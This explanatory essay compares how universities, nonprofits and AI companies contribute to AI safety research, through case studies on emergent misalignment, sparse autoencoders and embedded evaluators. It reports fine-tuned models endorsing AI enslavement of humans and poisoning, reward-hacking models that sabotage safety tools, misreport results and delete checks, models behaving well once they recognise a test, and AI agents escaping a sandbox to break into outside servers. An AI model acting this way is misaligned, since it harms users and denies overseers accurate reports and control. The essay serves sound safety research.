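This dispute is only partly about universities. Leech guessed that a third of the deliberate work took place at universities, but left it out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice. If deliberate work produced 70% of the value, as Buck says, and the university third was as valuable on average as the rest, then that third produced about 23% of the value. If academics also produced the other 30%, the universities' share comes to just over half.

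In another online discussion, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter suggested that the existing alignment community should decide which problems to solve, and academics should solve them once they were well enough defined. Another objected that interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. A reply named SHAP and LIME, two popular academic methods for explaining a model's predictions. Others complained that academics are slow and choose problems that will quickly yield a paper.

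Academics also train researchers. *AI x-risk reduction*, written by a researcher who had just joined the faculty at Cambridge, offers a guess that an academic could produce about 10 new researchers in five years, compared with three for someone in industry. A commenter asked whether a professor without enough compute might contribute mainly through students who leave for companies.

### What companies and universities publish

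Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided each paper among institutions according to where its authors worked.

| | Five companies | Six universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
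| Citations to them | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Share of papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |

Based on the shares, the companies published about 240 safety papers and the universities about 430. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. The companies' most cited safety work was on alignment and testing models. Universities were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias.

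Citations probably exaggerate the companies' lead, because researchers who use a popular model tend to cite the paper that introduced it. On the other hand, the database left out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues also counted only six universities, a small part of academia, and no nonprofits, so their totals miss some of the most influential outsiders, including the group that discovered emergent misalignment.

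### How the discovery happened

Owain Evans left the University of Oxford in 2022 to start Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the group was studying how much models know about themselves. It fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a small specialised dataset. A model fine-tuned on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, described its own approach as bold, although the examples never used words like "risk".

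The group next trained a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at only 40. Jan Betley of Truthful AI mentioned this to Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist at the Warsaw University of Technology, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused. When the researchers asked harmless questions instead, it produced answers saying that AIs should enslave humans and advising a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

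The fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley, Evans, Sztyber-Betley and five co-authors published the result in February 2025.

They also trained comparison models to find out which part of the data mattered. Evans (2025) describes the main ones in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given two months later.

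| Training data | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | Misaligned about 20% of the time |
| Secure code | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a stated reason | Almost never misaligned |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost never misaligned |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
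| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned when the question resembles the training data in format |

The third row is the most informative because the code was just as insecure, but the user wanted it, for example to teach a security course. The model therefore seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. The fourth row shows that the training did not simply remove the model's safeguards, since the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

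Evans suggests that an honest assistant would rarely write such code, so each example makes the model slightly more like a malicious one. Nothing in the data has the opposite effect. A simplified calculation shows why the user's request matters. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the assistant is honest. An honest assistant hides a flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so after two examples they are 2.5 to 1 in favour of malice. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would provide it, so the odds wouldn't change. Real training is much more gradual, and the resulting model still gives normal answers most of the time.

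OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o, so the team had to fine-tune it through the company's paid service. The team also had to use this service for two smaller OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave almost none unless the question asked for code. The team also fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers too, and its 32 billion parameters fit on a single H100 at two bytes each.

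The training was probably cheap. If each example contained 400 tokens (words or parts of words) and OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens, one pass through the data would cost $60. Staff time, including work on comparison models, probably cost far more.

### Smaller models and a look inside GPT-4o

By June 2025 two other groups had published follow-up studies. At Imperial College London, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Their co-author Neel Nanda worked at Google DeepMind, so the group was not entirely outside the frontier companies.

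The Imperial group's models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the answers made more sense than those of the models trained on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) note that a model with 14 billion parameters was enough to reach 40%, and that the Imperial group studied models as small as 0.5 billion. The group also produced the effect by adding a very small adjustment to just one of a model's many tables of weights. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, this kind of adjustment has 10,000 trainable numbers, compared with 25 million in the table itself. Having so few changes to examine makes it much easier to work out what the training did.

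Soligo and colleagues then measured the average difference between a model's internal activity during misaligned answers and during aligned ones. Adding this difference to an ordinary model's activity made the model misaligned. When they removed it from the activity of misaligned models, including ones trained on different data, those models behaved better.

Wang and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, could study GPT-4o itself. They reproduced the effect with insecure code and with incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Safety training made little difference, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree.

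Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a grader scores them. When the grader rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini became misaligned as well. A score carries much less information than a full example, so the researchers suspect that the training activates something already in the model. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes adopted another character, such as a "bad boy".

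To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, they used a sparse autoencoder to pick out concepts in its internal activity. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful training. They strengthened or weakened these features and identified the 10 with the greatest effect on misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

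The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It also gave an early warning, since it was already more active when 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared once bad data made up between 25% and 75% of the total, depending on the subject.

### Causes and fixes

*Nature* published a version of the original study in 2026, and later work such as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites both that version and the preprint. By then other groups were studying why the effect occurs and how to prevent it.

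In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues at the University of Bonn examined whether Wang and colleagues' explanation applied beyond GPT-4o. They studied four open-weight models and found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open training dataset for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

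*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the explanation more directly. It identified a pattern of activity common to four unrelated kinds of bad data and present before any fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during training prevented broad misalignment, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced broad misalignment. Editing the weights after training did not remove the tendency.

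Soligo and colleagues proposed that models learn to behave badly in general, even when the data only requires them to behave badly on one task, because the general solution is easier for training to find. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various training schedules to steer a model towards a narrower solution. None of them kept the model better aligned while teaching it the task equally well. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' explanation, although a different method might succeed.

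Fixes have proved less reliable than they first appeared. Wang and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice cut them to 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that retraining on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests, while the model still misbehaves when a prompt resembles the original training data. Diluting the bad data with good data had the same flaw, as did telling the model during training to misbehave.

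*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises doubts about emergent misalignment. It reproduced the effect, then found that a handful of good examples seemed to erase it. This apparent recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the two datasets. When the lengths were equalised, the models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable change inside the models. Other groups have found similar internal features in many models, so the effect is unlikely to be merely an artefact, but its rates and the speed of recovery may depend on details of the data that nobody intended to test.

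### What each kind of organisation could do

OpenAI could easily have made the original discovery, since it had the models and far more compute than Truthful AI. But Truthful AI was already asking models odd questions about themselves, and its researchers were free to change course when the answers were strange. Betley called the finding totally accidental. The discovery fits the economic case for academic freedom, although most of these researchers worked for a nonprofit rather than a university.

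Truthful AI also did not need OpenAI's approval to publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through the company's papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. OpenAI did publish unflattering results in its own study, such as the finding that the version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked a harmless question. But emergent misalignment was already public by then, so the study does not show that OpenAI would have announced it first.

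University researchers made the effect cheaper to study and tested explanations of it on open-weight models. A company or nonprofit could have done the same work, but it suited academics because the Imperial and Bonn groups had a specific effect to explain and a way to measure it, and they didn't need a frontier model. This supports the view that academics do well once someone has defined a problem, although OpenAI's researchers did equally well on this one.

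Only OpenAI could examine GPT-4o's internals, compare it with a version without safety training, and apply its own reinforcement learning to o3-mini. Outsiders could run similar experiments on open-weight models, as the Bonn group did, but they could not have checked whether the results held for the models OpenAI's customers were using.

As with research on drug targets, anyone could build on the published finding for free. Within four months, the original result had led to work at a university and a frontier company. Publicly invented drugs took far longer to reach the market, but nobody in these studies had to turn the finding into a product.

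### Whether outsiders could do it again

One success is weak evidence of how often outsiders make such discoveries, especially when the success is what made it famous. A fairer test would record who first found each unexpected behaviour that frontier developers described in their safety reports over a year. It would also have to count the years of work by outsiders that produced no discoveries.

The case is also weaker evidence for universities than for outsiders in general. Truthful AI led the work, although Evans had come from a university and an academic suggested one of the first tests. Universities may have contributed more by training the people involved than by employing them.

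Outsiders will soon lose part of the access that the discovery depended on. In May 2026 OpenAI announced restrictions on its fine-tuning service. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. After that date, they can keep using models they have already fine-tuned until OpenAI retires the underlying model, but an outside group could not repeat the GPT-4o experiment without a special arrangement.

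Ending the service may improve safety, because customers will no longer be able to misalign OpenAI's models, accidentally or deliberately, by fine-tuning them. A company could keep most of that benefit and still let approved researchers fine-tune its models under supervision.

A similar discovery would still be possible without OpenAI's service, because the effect also occurs in open-weight models. The original team saw it in one, and the Imperial group produced stronger versions in much smaller models. But researchers limited to open-weight models could miss an effect that occurs only in the most capable models. In the original study, GPT-4o was much more susceptible than GPT-4o mini, and Evans later found that the newer GPT-4.1 was even more susceptible.

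### A discovery that needed a company

In November 2025 Anthropic published a related finding that outsiders could not have made. Its researchers studied what happens when a model learns to cheat during the kind of training used for real products. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Anthropic had used those environments to develop Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this.

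The hints make the experiment somewhat artificial. OpenAI had earlier studied a version of o3-mini that learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks about 80% of the time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this model gave no broadly misaligned answers, but it was more likely than a comparison model to claim results it could not have obtained and to remove safety checks. The two companies' results differ in severity, but both suggest that cheating in training can lead to other kinds of deception.

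A university could build a programming task that is easy to cheat on and train an open-weight model on it to test whether emergent misalignment is possible. A Claude customer or a regulator would want to know whether the tasks Anthropic uses to train Claude can cause it, which this experiment would not show.

Anthropic's researchers relied on outsiders too, because they were looking for a phenomenon that Betley and colleagues had described nine months earlier. If Anthropic released some of the programming environments it no longer uses, academics could repeat the experiment on open-weight models and find out how much the result depends on the hints.

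## Sparse autoencoders: a method scaled up by companies and tested by outsiders

OpenAI's researchers found the "toxic persona" inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind invested in sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and MIT compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods usually performed better.

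### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, the list has about 3,600 numbers. Few of them seem to correspond to a recognisable concept on their own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than numbers, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

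A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the patterns again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a recent version. It first encodes the activations, x, as a much longer list of features, f:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets every feature below a threshold to zero, so only a few stay active. The autoencoder then uses the active features to reconstruct the activations:

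x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's pattern. The reconstruction, x̂, adds up the patterns of the active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength, plus a constant. Training on billions of tokens adjusts the weights, constants and thresholds to reduce the loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

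Suppose a model has only two activations, with values 3 and 4.5, and the autoencoder has learned the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Its loss is the squared error plus λ for each pattern it uses. It can reproduce the activations exactly by combining (1, 0) and (0, 1), for a loss of 2λ. It can also use (0.6, 0.8) alone at a strength of 5.4, which gives 3.24 and 4.32. The squared error is then 0.09, and the loss is 0.09 + λ. The single pattern has the lower loss whenever λ is above 0.09, so the researchers' choice of λ partly determines which concepts the autoencoder finds.

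After training the autoencoder, researchers usually have a language model label each feature based on the passages that activate it most. They can then watch for a feature, or strengthen it to change how the model being studied behaves.

Sparse autoencoders were attractive mainly because nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. With a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, a developer might notice a kind of deception it had never thought to test for. Lieberum and colleagues also mention fixing hallucinations and explaining unexpected behaviour. But nobody knows a model's true concepts, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how few features they needed for an accurate reconstruction. That is easy to measure, but it may be a poor guide to whether the features are useful.

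### From early experiments to Gemma Scope

By 2018 academics were breaking down representations of words into sparse combinations of meanings. In autumn 2023 a small group outside the large AI companies, led by Hoagy Cunningham, and a team at Anthropic published sparse autoencoders for language models within weeks of each other. The Anthropic team studied a model with a single layer. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were already using. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, the model's responses mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

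OpenAI soon did similar work on GPT-4. Outsiders could read about these results but found them hard to build on, because both models were closed. Most could not afford to train a full set of autoencoders on an open-weight model.

Google DeepMind removed that obstacle in August 2024 by releasing Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion version. To build it, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and stored about 22 million gigabytes of activations.

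Renting that much compute would now cost roughly $130,000, at $3 an hour for an H100 running at 40% of its top speed. A large grant could cover this, but not the engineers and storage as well. Without Gemma Scope, every university group would have had to repeat the work. Anyone who downloads it can study the 9-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

### Steering a model

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) published the Stanford test, *AxBench*, in January. They examined two layers in each of the two smaller Gemma models. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features and collected passages with and without each concept. Some of the contrasting passages used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only recognised the word. The 72,000 training examples for a layer cost less than $5 to generate.

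In the detection task, each method identified which passages contained the concept. Its score was the chance that it ranked a passage with the concept above one without it. In the steering task, each method was used to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on relevance, fluency and use of the concept. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

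| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering, 2-billion model (0–2) | Steering, 9-billion model (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled passages | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
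| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested | Not tested |

Prompting here means asking the model in words. Difference in means compares average activations on passages with and without the concept, as the Imperial group did with misaligned and aligned answers.

When Wu and colleagues used labelled passages to choose the feature, the autoencoders did much better at detection, so poor feature labels explain much of their low score. But anyone with labelled passages can use difference in means, which is simpler and did slightly better. Using labelled passages to choose the feature did not improve steering.

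The detection task was fairly easy, since a method that only counted words scored 0.914. Wu and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison, because they introduced their own steering method, which easily beat the autoencoders but also lost to prompting.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), at the Technical University of Denmark, argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. They developed a better way to select and label features, which brought the autoencoders close to LoRA's steering score. This is a large improvement, but LoRA scored well below prompting in the original test. The new procedure also relies on labelled examples, which the autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

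### Detecting concepts when data are poor

A month after the Stanford paper, an MIT team published a test of detection under harder conditions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They expected probes based on a few meaningful features to do best when the training data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the data the probes would be used on.

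They assembled 113 datasets and imagined a researcher who already has five standard kinds of probe. In most of the tests, they let this researcher use validation data to choose the best probe for each dataset, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without, then compared the results on unseen data. This avoids the common mistake of trying many autoencoders and reporting whichever does best on the final test.

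Adding the autoencoder probes did not help. With plentiful data, the researcher would have chosen them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They gave no meaningful improvement with scarce or unbalanced data, and they did worse than an ordinary probe when labels were wrong or the data changed. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on a French translation of the text.

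Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues could not reproduce it, and could not tell exactly why, because they did not have the one dataset behind Anthropic's result. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, while the MIT probes used only the last token. When the MIT team switched to Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

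In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they wanted the autoencoders to perform better, but promising results kept disappearing once they found a stronger method to compare with. For example, one autoencoder feature exposed ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset had marked as correct, but an ordinary probe found them too.

### Google DeepMind's own test and the reply from Anthropic

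Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary probe scored over 0.999 on the new data. Probes based on a single autoencoder feature did worse. Those using five or more features did nearly as well as the ordinary probe, but lost more accuracy on the new data.

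The team had suspected that Gemma Scope was at a disadvantage because its autoencoders had not been trained on chat conversations. Further training on conversations helped, but not enough. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, so the autoencoders could at best have tied with it on this test. The team did find the autoencoders useful for cleaning the data. One feature responded to question marks, which led the team to discover that only the harmless examples contained questions.

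The team decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of several failures, including those at Stanford and MIT. It suggested that the field had somewhat overinvested in the method.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce better probes. In Marks's view, the experiments tested whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on a few concepts, not whether the autoencoder has found the right ones. A fairer test would let people read the features and remove those that should not matter. Marks had helped do this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations partly from their gender. The researchers removed the gender-related features without using examples labelled by gender.

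Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words was later found to work well on the same task, but argued that other problems will have no such shortcut. For instance, it may be hard to collect data that distinguish a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's. Another commenter doubted that such problems would be common if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. Nobody has settled this, because the known test cases are easy enough for simpler methods to solve.

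### Where the method stands in 2026

Evidence against the method has continued to accumulate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and they recovered only 9% of those features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but the test allowed the results to be checked against the right answer, which is usually unknown.

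The companies still use the method for some purposes. Google released Gemma Scope 2, which covers models with up to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and presents a new version that averages over a whole turn of conversation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method, which trains one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this method to find cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Anthropic also released versions for open-weight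 models, so outsiders can test the method as they tested sparse autoencoders.

Both companies have also changed what they want from interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from reverse-engineering whole models to solving specific safety problems, chosen partly by comparative advantage. On 3 December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to break models down into understandable components, as sparse autoencoders try to do. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning and finding out why it happened.

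Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, raises a more basic challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that individual neurons in modern models are mostly understandable without an autoencoder. In preliminary checks of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activity were counted separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

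### Running experiments inside larger models

Gemma Scope gave academics sparse autoencoders, but only for fairly small models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets them experiment on the internals of much larger open-weight models that they could not run themselves. Northeastern University leads NDIF, with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

Researchers write an experiment on their own computer with NNsight, a free software package. For example, they might set three neurons in one layer to a high value and record how the model completes a sentence. NNsight converts the experiment into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. NDIF performs the operations as the model runs and returns only the results the researchers requested. Many people can share one copy of the model because their experiments do not permanently change it.

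Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF offered in a pilot, needs at least 11 H100s at two bytes per parameter, far more than most academics have. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) reviewed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 used much weaker models, which scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Far better open-weight models were available by then, so they attribute part of the gap to hardware and engineering.

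NDIF does not include closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a company could offer the same kind of access while keeping its weights secret. Anthropic already had an internal system with a similar purpose, but each user needed a separate copy of the model.

### Companies and academics in reversed roles

Company scientists at Bayer and Amgen checked academic findings before spending money on them, whereas academics checked sparse autoencoders after companies had already paid to develop the method. The academics could do this cheaply because the expensive work was finished and public. Both university papers appeared within about six months of Gemma Scope.

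The academics were not completely independent of the companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the senior author of the MIT study and had helped to create Gemma Scope. This makes the negative result more convincing in one respect, since Nanda had reason to hope the method would work. But it also means we can learn little from the case about what happens when a company opposes the test. Google DeepMind was not selling sparse autoencoders, so it had much less to lose from a bad result than GSK did with rosiglitazone.

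The academics also had a better reason to do this work than most people who replicate experiments. They designed new tests instead of repeating old ones, and the MIT study appeared at a leading machine-learning conference. Wu and colleagues published their code and data, so Jørgensen and Hansen could challenge their findings more easily than anyone could challenge Amgen's.

Companies later hired both students who led the MIT study. Joshua Engels joined Google DeepMind's team, and Subhash Kantamneni went to Anthropic, where he helped lead the work on natural language autoencoders.

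### Whether small models predict frontier models

The Stanford and MIT tests used models with at most 9 billion parameters. Their value to a frontier developer depends on how well their results predict results on frontier models, and there is limited evidence about that.

The Stanford scores suggest that results can carry over to a somewhat larger model. When scores are averaged across the two layers tested in each model, the 11 steering methods scored on both Gemma models rank in the same order. Detection rankings were less consistent. Sparse autoencoders came ninth of 12 methods on both models, but prompting rose from seventh on the smaller model to first on the larger, so a researcher who had tested only the smaller one would have underrated prompting.

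However, the larger model is only about four times the size of the smaller one and comes from the same family. Amazon's Ergo is about 120 times larger than the 9-billion-parameter Gemma. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main tests on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which shows that the result is not specific to Gemma, but not whether it holds for much larger models.

Some findings seem to hold across a wider range of models, such as the similar persona features in GPT-4o and the Bonn group's open-weight models. But Cammarata's essay suggests that the case for sparse autoencoders relied too much on small models. In Anthropic's one-layer model from 2023, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could interpret it, whereas most neurons in the far larger Qwen model appear to make sense. Cammarata also had better tools, so size may not be the only reason for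 the difference.

The tests could also underestimate what interpretability can do for frontier models. In the Stanford detection task, the concept was in the text, where prompting could find it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If a model's output conceals its intentions, examining its activations may be the only way to detect them. That is a reason to look inside models, but not necessarily with sparse autoencoders, since ordinary probes also use activations.

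Academics could extend the comparison by training autoencoders on one or two layers of a much larger open-weight model, which would cost far less than building another Gemma Scope. The last step has to come from a developer such as Anthropic, which could run the Stanford benchmark on a current Claude model with its own autoencoders and publish how each method ranked. If the ranking matched the one on Gemma, academics would have more reason to test the next method on small models first.

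## Outside assessors working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A company can test any method on its own unreleased models, but outsiders need the company's permission. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would give a few outside groups internal access to check the safety of their models. The groups differ in what they may examine and publish, and none of them is a university.

### What each kind of access can reveal

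Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators cannot audit a model properly if they can only send it questions and read the answers. They wanted evaluators to have access to the model's weights and activations, and to documents on how the company built and tested it. To limit leaks, they suggested that evaluators could work on the company's premises, as some now do.

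| Access | What evaluators can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | How often the model misbehaves on tasks they set | Misbehaviour that stops when the model recognises a test |
| The model's raw written reasoning | Some of the plans behind an answer | Plans the model does not write down |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities and tendencies hidden by safety training | How the model acquired them |
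| Activations or weights | Internal signs of deception, or of recognising a test | How the company uses and monitors the model |
| Internal documents, logs and staff | What training rewarded, and whether monitoring covers every use | Anything the company did not record or does not show them |

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, can badly undermine tests based on answers alone. If evaluators run 3,000 tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the model fails fewer than about 0.1% of such tests. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 300 were informative, and it could still fail up to 1% of the time in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, but access to activations might. Anthropic, for example, used its natural language autoencoders to find cases where Claude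 had recognised a test without mentioning it.

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing on the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the danger also depends on how the company monitors it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught this because the problem arose much earlier in development.

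Companies had already tried giving evaluators more access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. It explains that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can instead examine the evidence in private and publish their conclusions.

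METR's six-person team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors can, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and listed four groups, each with its own subject. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of the groups.

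| Assessor | Host | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models | Most internal tools and systems |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models undermine their safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
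| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's interpretability platform |

Goodfire's work is the least like independent evaluation. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work.

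The OpenAI arrangements are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

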